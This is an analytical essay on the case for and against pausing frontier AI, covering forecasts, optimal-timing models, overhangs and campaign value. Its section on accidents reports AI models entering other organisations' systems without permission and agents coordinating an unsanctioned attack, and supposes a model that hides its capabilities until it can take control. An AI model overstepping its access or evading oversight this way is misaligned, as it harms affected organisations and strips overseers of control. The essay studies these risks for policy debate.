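Corporate self-interest both raises and lowers the odds of restraint. Governments are more likely to adopt rules that suit the largest companies, because those rules have powerful supporters, but the same companies will also try to keep the rules loose enough to tolerate.

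### Amodei's view of a pause

Amodei made two statements within a week about stopping AI development that seem to conflict. In his November essay, he called stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable", citing the danger of authoritarian states building AI first, its great benefits, and his belief that people can build it safely. On 6 December he wrote that if a pause were truly global, verifiable and included China, "then yes, we should do it". He thought the chances of such a pause, and especially of keeping it going for long, were "very low", "but we should try". The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026) quotes the December statement.

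The two statements are compatible on feasibility, since he still expects that a pause won't happen. They differ more on whether a pause would be desirable. A verified global pause would address his fear that an authoritarian state would develop advanced AI first, but it would delay the benefits of AI as much as any other pause. He now seems willing to accept that delay for what he estimates would be at least one or two extra years of safety work.

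He thinks a looser global slowdown is more realistic, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). Democracies would slow their own companies while using security measures and export controls to hold China back, and China would limit its own AI because the technology could threaten the Communist Party. This wouldn't require a treaty, but Chinese leaders would have to fear AI enough to restrain it while the US is openly trying to keep them behind.

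China's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied on 8 December, calling for "genuine multilateralism", a global framework based on broad consensus, and prompt measures to keep AI from getting out of control. She neither accepted nor rejected a pause. She did not offer to negotiate one either, but her reply gives the American government an opening to propose talks if it wants to.

### The Swift Centre forecast

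The most direct estimate of the odds comes from a panel of professional forecasters at the Swift Centre, commissioned by the funder Macroscopic Ventures. Oscar published the results on 8 December 2026 in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*. TED-AI means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The forecasters estimated the chance that pacing would delay TED-AI by at least one, six, 12 and 24 months. They made separate estimates for pacing required by the US government and for deliberate pacing of any kind, including voluntary measures. Their combined estimate was a 19% chance that deliberate pacing of some kind would cause a delay of at least a year.

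The forecasters behind that number disagreed widely. Four gave a 25–30% chance that US government rules would cause even one month of delay, and four gave 55–70%. The lower group tended to expect TED-AI sooner, which would leave the government little time to act. The forecasters also disagreed about how fast China would catch up if the US slowed down alone, and about how likely a deal between the two countries was. Partly as a result, their estimates of the chance that a one-year delay would stretch to two years ranged from 17% to 80%.

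Some of them thought companies' voluntary actions might already have guaranteed a month of delay. Getting the whole industry to slow down would probably take a government. They thought American states were more likely to try than the federal government but less able to cause a long delay. A federal law would need either the president's support or two-thirds of both houses of Congress.

The last requirement matters a great deal if AI progresses as fast as many forecasters expect. In an example Oscar gives, TED-AI has about an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 without pacing. Trump's term runs until January 2029, so on that timetable supporters of federal pacing would probably have to persuade or override him rather than wait for his successor.

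Oscar also combined the panel's forecast with the AI Futures Project's dates and found that pacing delayed the median arrival date of TED-AI by seven to nine months. The average delay was about eight months, but the median delay was only about four, so the average depends heavily on a small chance of a very long delay. Oscar assumed for this calculation that pacing is equally likely whether AI arrives early or late, but expects it to be more likely if AI arrives late, because governments would have more time to understand the problem and pass laws.

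The 19% covers every kind of deliberate pacing, not only a treaty. Larsen and Dean estimate that a strict American cap on compute for capability research could by itself cause a one-year delay. The chance that a treaty delays TED-AI by at least a year must therefore be lower than 19%, unless only a treaty could cause such a delay.

The panel's numbers imply even lower odds for MIRI's halt or Plan A, since both would need to last a decade or more. Multiplying the combined 19% by the panel's range of 17% to 80% gives a rough chance of 3% to 15% for a delay of two years or more from any cause, and a treaty could account for only part of that.

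The chance that countries sign a treaty could be higher than the chance of a delay, because a signed treaty might fail to delay anything. A halt that began after TED-AI had arrived but before anyone built superintelligence would not count towards the 19%, though it might be the most valuable kind. The forecast also does not cover whether anyone would use the extra time well.

The estimate deserves some weight, since generalist forecasters with good records are usually strong on near-term questions. Oscar recommends treating it as one input among several, because it comes from a single small panel and nobody will be able to check it properly. That would require knowing when TED-AI would have arrived without pacing. Oscar also wonders whether the forecasters underrated the chance that a short pause would give governments time to organise a longer one. This is the same problem as in the 4% and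 17% example, where success at one step makes the next more likely.

### Whether a serious accident would help

The Swift Centre forecasters thought government action was more likely after a catastrophe caused by AI. The incidents of 2026 offer a small test of that idea. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, Anthropic reported four cases in which its models had got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents of their own. Basu describes the White House accord as Washington's response to these failures. The accidents did limited damage, yet within about two months they led to a voluntary agreement from a president who opposed regulation, so a worse accident could plausibly lead to stronger action.

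It wouldn't necessarily achieve restraint, though. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident caused no known deaths, yet American regulators didn't approve construction of another reactor until 2012. Rising costs had already put many buyers off, but the accident made matters much worse for the industry. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was far more frightening, but its results were more mixed. Within a year the US and the Soviet Union had a hotline and a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, but they went on testing underground, and the Soviet arsenal kept growing until the 1980s.

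AI is closer to nuclear weapons than to nuclear power in this respect. American electricity companies could burn coal instead, and building fewer reactors didn't put the country at risk of losing a war. A government that believes AI will determine who dominates the world may respond to an accident with hotlines, safety checks and secrecy while continuing to race.

The political response would depend heavily on whom people blamed. If an American company's model escaped and shut down hospitals, voters would want controls on that company and others like it. If a Chinese model did the same damage, many American politicians would conclude that the US needed stronger AI to defend itself. An attack by criminals using AI would probably lead to limits on public access, like the ones the White House imposed in June. Those limits would do little to prevent loss of control of AI.

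Oscar points out that if AI is very dangerous, serious warnings such as accidents are more likely, and so is major pacing. Multiplying the average risk by the average chance of pacing therefore slightly overstates the overall risk. For example, suppose AI is equally likely to carry a 40% or a 5% risk of catastrophe, pacing would halve either risk, and the chance of pacing is 30% in the dangerous case and 8% in the safer one. The average chance of pacing is then 19%, as in the forecast. Using only the averages gives an overall risk of 20.4%, but the correct figure is 19.4%.

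Even that small improvement assumes that dangerous AI gives some warning. A system capable enough to take control might also be capable enough to avoid getting caught beforehand, and then there would be no smaller accident to alarm anyone.

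## What delay is worth, and what it can cost

Delay gives researchers time to make AI safer, but in the meantime people go on dying of cancer and old age, and the world stays exposed to wars and pandemics. If superintelligence worked as intended, it could prevent many of those deaths. A year of delay is therefore worthwhile only if the reduction in risk from AI outweighs the harm from waiting. A simple model helps to compare the two.

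### The basic model

Let *R*(*t*) be the risk of an AI catastrophe if someone builds superintelligence *t* years from now. Let *h* be the background risk, the yearly chance of death or global catastrophe from everything except AI. In this model, superintelligence that goes well ends the background risk completely. To reach a good outcome, people have to survive the wait, which has a probability of *e*⁻ʰᵗ, and then survive the arrival of superintelligence, which has a probability of 1 − *R*(*t*). The best time to build is when the product of these two probabilities is highest.

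Waiting is worthwhile as long as *R* falls by more than *h*(1 − *R*) per year. The factor 1 − *R* appears because someone who dies during the wait misses out only if superintelligence would have gone well. For example, if *R* is 20% and *h* is 2.5%, *R* has to fall by more than two percentage points a year.

How fast the risk falls matters more than how high it starts. With *h* at 2.5%, a 50% risk that halves every 50 years falls by only about 0.7 percentage points in the first year. It would have to fall by 1.25 points for waiting to be worthwhile, so waiting makes matters worse despite the high risk. A 5% risk that halves every year falls fast enough to justify waiting about six months. The starting level still has some effect, because people who are almost certain to die in an AI catastrophe have little to lose by waiting, so at a 99% risk even a tiny yearly fall is enough.

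*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) presents an early version of this model, in which the risk falls by a constant proportion each year. It is then best to build when *R* reaches *h*/(*h* + *k*), where *k* is the rate of the fall (ln 2 divided by the time the risk takes to halve).

The answer depends heavily on *h*. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) uses 2.5% for people alive today. Carlsmith uses 0.75% for individual deaths and 0.1% for existential catastrophes (those that would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects) from causes other than AI. The table applies all three values to an invented case in which the AI risk starts at 20% and halves every five years. Building superintelligence immediately would give an 80% chance of a good outcome in every row.

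| Background risk per year | Best delay | AI risk by then | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (Bostrom, existing people) | 2 years | 15% | 81% |
| 0.75% (Carlsmith, individual deaths) | 10 years | 5% | 88% |
| 0.1% (Carlsmith, other existential risks) | 24 years | 0.7% | 97% |

In the top row, even the best delay adds less than one percentage point to the chance of a good outcome, and a ten-year delay would cut that chance to 74%. In the bottom row, the first two years of delay add nearly five points. Halving *h* lengthens the best delay by four or five years in this example. This matters because *h* should include only the danger that superintelligence would remove, and superintelligence may not remove all of the background risk at once. Carlsmith expects that the years after its arrival could still be dangerous.

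The value of *h* also varies between decision-makers. Binder points out that a government cares about its own survival as well as humanity's. In this example, a government that saw a 1% yearly chance of being destroyed in a war would build superintelligence at a 7% risk of catastrophe, about ten times the level best for humanity.

### Existing people and future people

Bostrom's position surprised many readers because he had spent two decades warning about human extinction. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. The background risk of 2.5% (1/40) comes from his estimate that people alive today have 40 years left on average. He assumes that superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to build it now or never, building it would lengthen the average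 life as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97% (1 − 40/1,400).

That number comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%.

Bostrom then lets people choose when to build. Unlike the basic model, his formula counts the years people live while they wait and assumes a small death rate afterwards. It gives a best delay of 2.2 years for the example above. If people care 3% less about each successive year, the best delay rises to 3.4 years, because an extra millennium far in the future is worth less to them. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best delay drops to zero, because impatient people want the better life sooner. In most of the cases he tries, the best delay is between zero and a few years.

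Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's 2.5% is considerably too high but hasn't fully traced why their figures differ. The likely reason is that 1/40 spreads the deaths of today's population evenly over time, whereas most people now alive are young enough that their deaths will come later. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population, so Carlsmith's rate is better for a delay of a few years. Over several decades the rate would climb as today's population aged, so the ten-year delay in the table is probably a little long.

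Individuals can also differ greatly from the average. In the example, someone with a 6% chance of dying each year would do best if superintelligence arrived at once. A healthy teenager could wait for decades. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want it sooner, so a policy that gave extra weight to the worst off would shorten the delay.

Better medicine could ease the conflict. Bostrom says that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for superintelligence might make sense. But he doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach billions of people. This assumption is one of the most important in his analysis, and he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is.

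All of this considers only the interests of existing people, a stance Bostrom calls "person-affecting", and he says his results don't by themselves support any particular policy. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) instead counts every future life equally. On that view, the stakes include billions of years of civilisation, and lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. The deaths of individuals during a delay hardly affect the answer. The main reason not to wait is the chance that something else destroys civilisation first, which is why the 0.1% figure applies.

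Someone who accepts that view has to treat shorter lives and avoidable suffering among people alive today as negligible. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* disputes that utilitarianism leads to that view. A strict utilitarian counts well-being wherever it occurs, so the value of delay could also depend on whether AI systems that replaced humanity would have good lives.

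The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, criticizes Bostrom's narrower analysis on different grounds. He says that people care about more than the length and comfort of their own lives, and that hardly anyone would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. He thinks developers should get the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. His point about what people actually want is good, but the consent test is harder to apply, because a long halt would also lead to deaths among people who never agreed to it.

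Participants in the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* disagreed about how much existing people care about the distant future. One side pointed out that governments plan to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years. The other cited falling birth rates and a survey in which people, when asked in the simplest way, did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad. Both sides agreed that most people give future people some weight, but neither kind of evidence settles how much weight they should get.

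A person who gave equal weight to the 0.75% and 0.1% versions of the calculation would choose a delay of about 14 years in the example. The ethical dispute matters less for short delays. One year of delay adds 0.5 points to the chance of a good outcome at Bostrom's rate, two points at Carlsmith's rate for individuals and 2.5 points at his rate for civilisation. People with these different values could therefore support the same one-year slowdown, provided the risk falls at the assumed rate, but they would disagree strongly about a halt lasting decades.

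### How quickly the risk falls

Delay makes AI safer only if people use the time to study models, test ways of controlling them and improve security, and governments use it to write rules. The five-year halving time in the example is a guess, and nobody has measured the real one.

Amodei bases his hopes for an extra year or two on current models, which he considers an almost endless source of insight into what goes wrong when companies build AI badly. In his November essay, he argues that the danger depends on how companies train their models and how societies govern them, so he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The criticism is fair, because Amodei's point that people can change the odds leaves open how fast they can do it.

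Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think it will take many years to know with high confidence how to align superintelligence. They don't believe a year or two would be enough, even if AI speeds up the research, and they call the companies' plans for using AI in this way "nebulous".

Part of this disagreement is about the goal. Amodei claims that a year or two would greatly reduce the risk, whereas Lifland asks how long it would take to make the risk very small. Both could be right if progress were fairly quick. The table again starts from a 20% risk and shows how much depends on the rate of progress.

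| AI risk halves every | Risk after two years | Time to reach 1% | Best delay at *h* = 0.75% | Best delay at *h* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5% | 4 years | 4 years | 7 years |
| 5 years | 15% | 22 years | 10 years | 24 years |
| 10 years | 17% | 43 years | 10 years | 38 years |
| 25 years | 19% | 108 years | None | 63 years |

If the risk halves every year, a two-year delay achieves most of what Amodei hopes for, and the risk falls to 1% in only four years. A two-year delay makes little difference if the risk takes ten years to halve. As in Bostrom's own results, the fourth column also shows that very fast and very slow safety progress both favour a shorter delay than moderate progress does. When progress is very fast, most of the work is soon done, and when it is very slow, the reduction in risk doesn't make up for the deaths during the delay.

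Progress is unlikely to follow such a smooth curve in practice. Bostrom expects it to be moderate while researchers have only weaker models to study, then very rapid for a few weeks or months once they have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, because they could study that system directly and use its abilities to help them. He expects about another year of fast progress, then several years at roughly the earlier moderate pace, and very slow progress after that. He therefore recommends moving quickly towards advanced AI and pausing briefly just before its full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some of his scenarios, the best plan includes speeding up the early stage.

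This plan depends on the burst of progress happening and on developers stopping in time to use it. A company would have to recognise the right moment, hold back its most valuable product, and protect it from thieves, who would not be bound by the pause. Recursive self-improvement might also take AI past that point within months. An earlier slowdown wastes some time on weaker models but leaves more room for error.

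Carlsmith's staged regime lies between the two. He expects the easiest safety gains to come early in a delay, and he wants developers to weigh the benefits and drawbacks again at every new level of capability. He warns advocates of restraint against demanding near-proof of safety before lifting it. In the example with a background risk of 0.1%, the best time to build is when the AI risk has fallen to 0.7%. Waiting for it to fall to 0.01% would take another 31 years, and the extra exposure to other disasters would lower the chance of a good outcome by about two percentage points.

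Nobody will know the exact risk, so a good rule has to respond to evidence. Bostrom models that evidence as a series of imperfect safety tests. Developers run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a system with a 30% risk has a 30% chance of failing each test. Such tests can expose a terrible system, because it fails repeatedly, but they can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. Even so, a plan that shortened the delay after passes and lengthened it after failures did better in his model than any fixed date.

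### Waiting for smarter humans

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, whose researchers drafted the treaty for a global halt, want to use the time differently. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that even today's most brilliant people aren't clever enough to align superintelligence. Carlsmith describes their plan as stopping AI development, finding ways to enhance human intelligence, and letting the enhanced humans solve alignment.

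Carlsmith thinks that getting this research from enhanced humans would probably take more than a decade. Scientists would have to make the enhancement work, create people who had it, and then wait for them to do the research at the speed of a biological brain. Copying a human brain into a computer could remove the last delay, since the copies could run faster and in large numbers, but he thinks reliable copies are still far off. By one estimate he cites, fewer than 500 people work directly on the problem, so a huge increase in effort might help. Enhanced humans could also want power for themselves, which is the same kind of danger people fear from AI.

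The plan also shows a limit of the rule for when to wait, which depends only on how fast the risk is falling now. Suppose the AI risk would stay at 95% for 25 years and then drop to 10% once enhanced humans had done their work. Under the rule, waiting would not be justified on any day in the first 25 years. But building immediately gives a 5% chance of a good outcome, while waiting the full 25 years gives 75% at an annual background risk of 0.75%, or 48% even at Bostrom's 2.5%. People that pessimistic about alignment have good reason to want a very long halt. They also need it to last the full 25 years, because a halt that collapsed after ten would gain them almost nothing.

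### More power in fewer hands

Besides the background risk during a delay, the methods used to restrain AI can also do harm. Carlsmith worries most about concentration of power. Countries might merge their AI work into a single international project, or one country might use overwhelming military strength to stop everyone else. Whoever controlled the surviving project could dominate the world. Carlsmith also finds the surveillance needed to check for secret research on algorithms frightening in itself, more so than the monitoring of chips.

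This difficulty is mostly international, because rival countries have no neutral regulator to trust. Within a country, a regulator can restrain AI companies without building AI, just as the US Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft without building any. A company that slows down on its own also gains no power over anyone else.

Unrestrained development could concentrate power too, and perhaps more quickly. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of the Oxford philosopher's views, explains that under steady progress a laboratory that starts a year behind stays about a year behind. If AI begins to improve itself rapidly, the first laboratory to get there could gain a lead equivalent to many years. Slowing self-improvement would keep the competitors closer together. This is a strong argument for a halt when the alternative is an uncontrolled race, but it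 doesn't justify every design for one. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies and giving their powers an expiry date.

Karpf addresses the domestic version of this problem, asking who should set the pace and whether the AI industry should regulate itself at all. Voluntary pacing leaves the decision with a few executives. A law would give it to officials whom voters can at least replace. But Bostrom warns that a national ban might exempt military work. AI development would then continue with more secrecy and a greater emphasis on weapons.

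A halt could also become permanent by accident. Bostrom imagines officials who are always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, so each generation postpones the decision again. In the basic model, never building superintelligence eventually leads to certain disaster, because even a 0.1% yearly risk accumulates, though only to about 10% over a century. A halt that ran ten years too long would therefore add about one percentage point to the risk for future generations, while existing people would lose considerably more.

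### Ground lost to authoritarian states

Restraint could let authoritarian states catch up with or overtake democracies, either because only the democracies slow down or because a long pause gives everyone else time. In Carlsmith's worst case, an authoritarian state uses AI to gain permanent military and economic dominance.

The value of a pause depends partly on how bad permanent authoritarian rule over the world would be compared with extinction. Suppose a pause would lower the risk of extinction from AI by three percentage points but raise the chance of such rule by five. If such rule would be half as bad as extinction, the pause would do as much good on balance as cutting extinction risk by half a point. If it would be equally bad, the pause would do as much harm as raising extinction risk by two points.

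Supporters of restraint reply that the second number can be kept small. An agreement could in principle freeze every country in place, and Lifland's proposed American pause would end if China refused to negotiate. These are good answers if the US can verify what China is doing and can resume quickly, but they are weaker if approving new models means showing American methods to Chinese inspectors.

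### A sudden jump when the limits lift

Many policies would restrict only some parts of AI development. *We're Not Ready* (Karnofsky, 2023) describes a temporary ban on large training runs during which companies could keep building chips, improving algorithms and refining finished models. Once the ban ended or someone got around it, progress might be far faster than it would have been without the ban, and the international race fiercer.

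The jump could be large. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, two years of unrestricted work on algorithms would make training eight times as efficient. As soon as the ban ended, a company could train a model that would have taken eight times as much compute two years earlier, without any extra chips. Society would have had no experience with the models in between, and safety researchers would have had no chance to study them.

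This stored-up progress, called an overhang, makes AI arrive more abruptly, but normally no sooner than it would have without a ban, so some of the delay usually remains. Policymakers can reduce the jump by capping the compute that companies use for research, which also slows algorithmic progress, and by raising the limits in small steps rather than lifting them all at once. The objection is therefore much stronger against a six-month ban on training than against a gradual cap.

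### Political backlash

A campaign for restraint can do harm even if no government adopts the policy. In one possible failure that Bostrom lists, campaigners call for a pause, nobody listens, no catastrophe follows, and the campaigners lose their credibility. In another, a pause comes too early to be useful, and the public won't support a second one when it matters. AI companies might unite against the campaigners and push their own safety researchers aside. A few supporters might turn violent, which would make sensible compromise much harder.

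Bad rules could also discredit good ones. Companies might spend their time on paperwork that doesn't reduce risk, and people would remember that when better rules were proposed.

Bostrom also accepts that a failed campaign might raise funding for safety research as a more acceptable alternative, and might lead governments to prepare more seriously. The record since 2023 gives only weak support to his worst fears. No laboratory paused in response to that year's open letter, and the predicted disaster didn't come within six months. Yet by 2026 more than a thousand employees of the leading companies were asking for the means to slow down. We can't tell whether the letter helped bring this about or delayed it, but it plainly didn't make the subject taboo.

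### Rising biological risk

The basic model keeps *h* constant, but the world might become more dangerous during a delay. Carlsmith's main example is biology. Existing AI models could help more people make dangerous pathogens, and defences might not keep up. Superintelligence might have provided better defences, so each extra year without it would be riskier than the last.

Nobody has a good measurement of this. In the model, if AI risk starts at 20% and halves every five years, raising the background existential risk from 0.1% to 0.5% a year shortens the best delay from 24 years to 13. Raising it to 1% shortens it to eight. Biological danger is therefore a serious argument against a halt lasting decades, but a much weaker one against a delay of a year or two.

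It can also be an argument for acting earlier. If the models that come just before superintelligence are the ones that make biological attacks easy, then a pause that starts after companies release them would keep the world at its most dangerous stage. Stopping sooner would avoid this, although governments can't recall models whose weights are already public. Existing AI could meanwhile help develop vaccines and detect outbreaks, which would lower *h* and make waiting less dangerous.

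### The case against a pause in 2026

In 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would probably backfire, and much of her argument still holds. Safety researchers learn by building models, finding what goes wrong and fixing it. A pause interrupts this process and leaves them studying systems that differ more and more from the ones that will eventually matter.

Amodei dismissed a pause in 2023 on the grounds that the models were too simple to be worth studying, but the same reasoning can be used against a pause now. If researchers could learn too little about the models of 2026 by studying those of 2023, they might also learn too little about superintelligence by studying today's. A sceptic could reasonably suspect that the present will always seem like the right time to pause.

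The sceptics also have new evidence on overhangs. AI models now do a growing share of AI research, so during a ban on training new models, companies could use their existing ones to keep improving algorithms. Poorly enforced rules would still favour the least cautious developers. Karnofsky describes regulation with so many loopholes that it amounts to an honour system, in which the people most worried about the risks leave the field and the least worried race ahead.

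Ord expects agreement between the US and China to become more likely as more capable AI systems make the danger visible. A pause that stopped those systems from appearing could therefore deprive governments of the evidence that would persuade them to prolong it.

These are strong arguments against a short, general pause on a fixed date, but they don't show that the fastest possible pace is best. Researchers can't correct mistakes in a model if its successor arrives before they have understood it. A slower pace would give them more time with each generation of models while still letting them see the next. They already have plenty to study, since AI agents coordinated an unsanctioned attack in July 2026. That attack actually happened, whereas the 2023 warnings relied on people imagining what AI might do. The sceptics' case is weakest if AI improves itself so quickly that the cycle of building,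 testing and correcting breaks down even without a pause.

### Counting the harm

A possible harm is a negative term in the sum. Its size is the chance of the harm multiplied by how much it would lower the chance of a good outcome. For a long-shot policy, the sum should include the harm done by a failed attempt, because failure is by far the most likely result. The table uses invented numbers for a campaign for an international agreement.

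| Result of the campaign | Chance | Effect on the chance of a good outcome | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A well-designed agreement | 5% | +10 points | +0.50 |
| A badly designed agreement | 10% | −3 points | −0.30 |
| No agreement, some backlash | 85% | −0.2 points | −0.17 |
| Total | 100% | | +0.03 |

The second and third rows cancel nearly all of the value in the first, which on its own would make the campaign look excellent. If a failed campaign subtracted 0.3 points instead of 0.2, the total would be negative. If failure brought in more money for safety research and so had a small positive effect, the total would be several times larger.

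In this example, campaigners would do more good by opposing badly designed versions of their own policy than by making the good version slightly more likely. Halving the chance of a bad agreement would increase the total from 0.03 to 0.17 points. Raising the chance of a good agreement from 5% to 6%, at the expense of the last row, would increase the total from 0.03 to about 0.13.

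## How to value a policy that will probably fail

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a treaty to stop frontier AI development has a 5% chance of success and would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points if it succeeded. Multiplying the two gives an expected reduction of 0.5 points. The value of further campaigning for the treaty is its marginal effect, meaning the change it makes, because the 5% chance exists without it. If the campaign raises the chance from 5% to 5.5%, it cuts the expected risk by 0.05 points, a tenth of the first figure.

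Working on the same treaty could be worth nothing. If its success depends entirely on whether two leaders come to fear AI, and nothing outsiders do affects them, the chance stays at 5% however much campaigners spend. A less likely policy might then be a better choice. If it had the same benefit and only a 1% chance of success, a campaign that doubled that chance would cut the risk by 0.1 points, twice as much as the treaty campaign in the earlier example.

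Effort can also improve a policy rather than make it more likely to succeed. If a lawyer closes a loophole so that the treaty would cut the risk by 11 points instead of 10, that work is worth 5% of one point, which is again 0.05 points. For small changes, the value of effort is roughly *V* × Δ*p* + *p* × Δ*V*, where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is the benefit of success and Δ means "the change in". The overall chance of success affects only the second term, the value of improving the policy, which is zero if nobody will sign the treaty. Any harm from a failed attempt must still be subtracted.

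The arithmetic is easy for anyone who knows Δ*p*. Unfortunately nobody can run history twice, once with the campaign and once without it.

### Votes and tipping points

Voting is the best-studied case of a tiny chance to change something large. One vote decides a US presidential election only if the voter's state is necessary for an electoral college win and the other votes in that state are tied. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) multiplied those two chances for the 2008 election, using state forecasts from a week before. They estimated that the average voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the result, rising to about 1 in 10 million in the states with the highest chances, such as Colorado and Virginia. For the 2016 election, Gelman (2016) put the chance at 1 in a million in New Hampshire and Colorado, and at practically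 zero in safe states such as Oklahoma.

A chance that small can still be worth taking. If the better candidate would make each of 300 million Americans $100 better off, the total gain is $30 billion, and a 1 in 60 million chance of producing it is worth $500. The voter's own expected gain is a tiny fraction of a cent, so only someone who cares about other people has this reason to vote.

Toby Ord's *A new argument for estimating the probability* (2024) gives a short proof that the chance of one vote being decisive can't be much smaller than one divided by the number of voters, unless the result is a foregone conclusion. The proof assumes only that the probability distribution of the vote share has a single peak. Suppose the underdog has a 10% chance of winning. That 10% is spread over the half of the range where the underdog gets more than half the votes. Because the distribution has a single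 peak, a near-tie is at least as likely as the average result in that half, so the chance that one vote is decisive is at least about 0.2 divided by the number of voters. Each vote is less likely to be decisive in a bigger electorate, but more people benefit when one is.

A treaty campaign has tipping points, as an election does, such as winning the last senator needed for a majority or giving the briefing that changes a president's mind. Most letters, meetings and donations change nothing, but a few change a great deal. Nobody knows beforehand which ones will matter, so it makes sense to value each at their average effect. But if no effort the campaigners can manage would give the treaty a realistic chance, that average can be close to zero, as it is for votes in a safe state like Oklahoma.

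One way to model this is to assume that a campaign multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same factor whatever the starting chance. Raising the chance from 5% to 5.5% multiplies the odds by about 1.11. The table shows what the same campaign would do from other starting points, for a policy that cuts risk by 10 percentage points.

| Chance before | Chance after | Cut in catastrophe risk |
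|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.55% | 0.005 points |
| 5% | 5.5% | 0.05 points |
| 20% | 21.7% | 0.17 points |
| 50% | 52.5% | 0.25 points |
| 95% | 95.5% | 0.05 points |

On this assumption, if one policy starts out ten times less likely than another, the same campaigning raises its chance of success only about a tenth as much. But the assumption is only a default. A policy may be unlikely because powerful people have considered it and said no, or because hardly anyone has asked them. If hardly anyone has asked, campaigning should help much more than the table implies.

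### What lobbying achieves

*Lobbying and Policy Change*, by the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and his colleagues, followed 98 issues in Washington, most of them for about four years, and recorded who was involved, what resources they had and who got what they wanted. Sixty per cent of the campaigns failed to change policy. Resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure, and existing policy had a huge advantage. Yackee (2010), reviewing the book, adds that policy did change on the other 40% of issues, often in a major way.

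These results are consistent with money making a large difference. Suppose half the campaigns were rich and half were poor, with 40% succeeding overall. If wealth explained 5% of the variation, about 51% of the rich campaigns would succeed and about 29% of the poor ones. That is a big difference to anyone paying for a campaign, although a correlation can't show that the money caused it. Money might also matter more than the correlation suggests. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) points out that resources on opposing sides tend to cancel out. A side that stopped spending could therefore lose badly, even if spending usually gives neither side an advantage.

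The study is moderately encouraging for small groups. Citizens' organisations made up about a quarter of the major participants, well above their share of the lobbyists whom the researchers first contacted. However, most of the 98 issues were like the retirement age for airline pilots. Policies rarely changed when party leaders opposed the change, and stopping frontier AI is a far bigger request. A 40% success rate for ordinary lobbying is therefore almost no evidence about the chance of a treaty, and even weaker evidence about how much one campaign could change that chance.

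### Partial success and plans kept ready

A campaign that fails to get its treaty may still help bring about a weaker policy. Suppose the campaign above also raises the chance of a national compute cap from 15% to 16%, and the cap would cut risk by two points. That adds 0.02 points to the expected risk reduction of 0.05 points. Carlsmith thinks even limited or temporary restraint can make a significant difference, so judging a campaign only by its most ambitious goal will often undervalue it. He also notes that countries can use inducements and threats to secure international restraint, so some form of it is more likely than a treaty that everyone joins willingly.

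An expert who publicly calls a treaty hopeless slightly lowers its chances, because countries in a stag hunt cooperate only if they expect others to. Experts should still be honest about the odds, but this effect is a reason not to call a treaty "impossible" when they mean that it is unlikely.

Governments can also do much more than usual when they are frightened. Carlsmith borrows an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, who point out that the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people in the Second World War and spent about $6 trillion in today's money. This is good evidence of what governments can do once they see a threat, as the Allies did, but it isn't evidence that AI will frighten them in time.

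If political will might arrive suddenly, it helps to have a plan already written. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and much of it came from proposals that officials already had, some of which Congress had previously rejected. (The Act's critics would say that this also shows the danger of having a bad plan ready.) Suppose there is a 20% chance of an AI crisis that makes strict rules possible, and a well-prepared draft would raise the chance of good rules in that crisis from 10% to 15%. If the rules would cut risk by five percentage points, the draft is worth 0.2 × 0.05 × 5, or 0.05 points. That equals the value of the whole treaty campaign, and a handful of researchers might be able to write the draft.

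A draft has to stay current, though, and MIRI's 2025 treaty already needs updating for models that can help with AI research. Someone has to pay researchers to keep revising the draft, possibly for years, in case a crisis comes.

### Hits-based giving

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gave the best-known defence of funding projects that will probably fail, an approach he called "hits-based giving". A $1 million grant that certainly prevents 500 deaths has the same expected value (the average result weighted by probability) as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000, so a funder who cares about expected value should be willing to back either. Karnofsky was open to grants with more than a 90% chance of failure, and suspected that a few enormous successes account for much of the good that philanthropy does.

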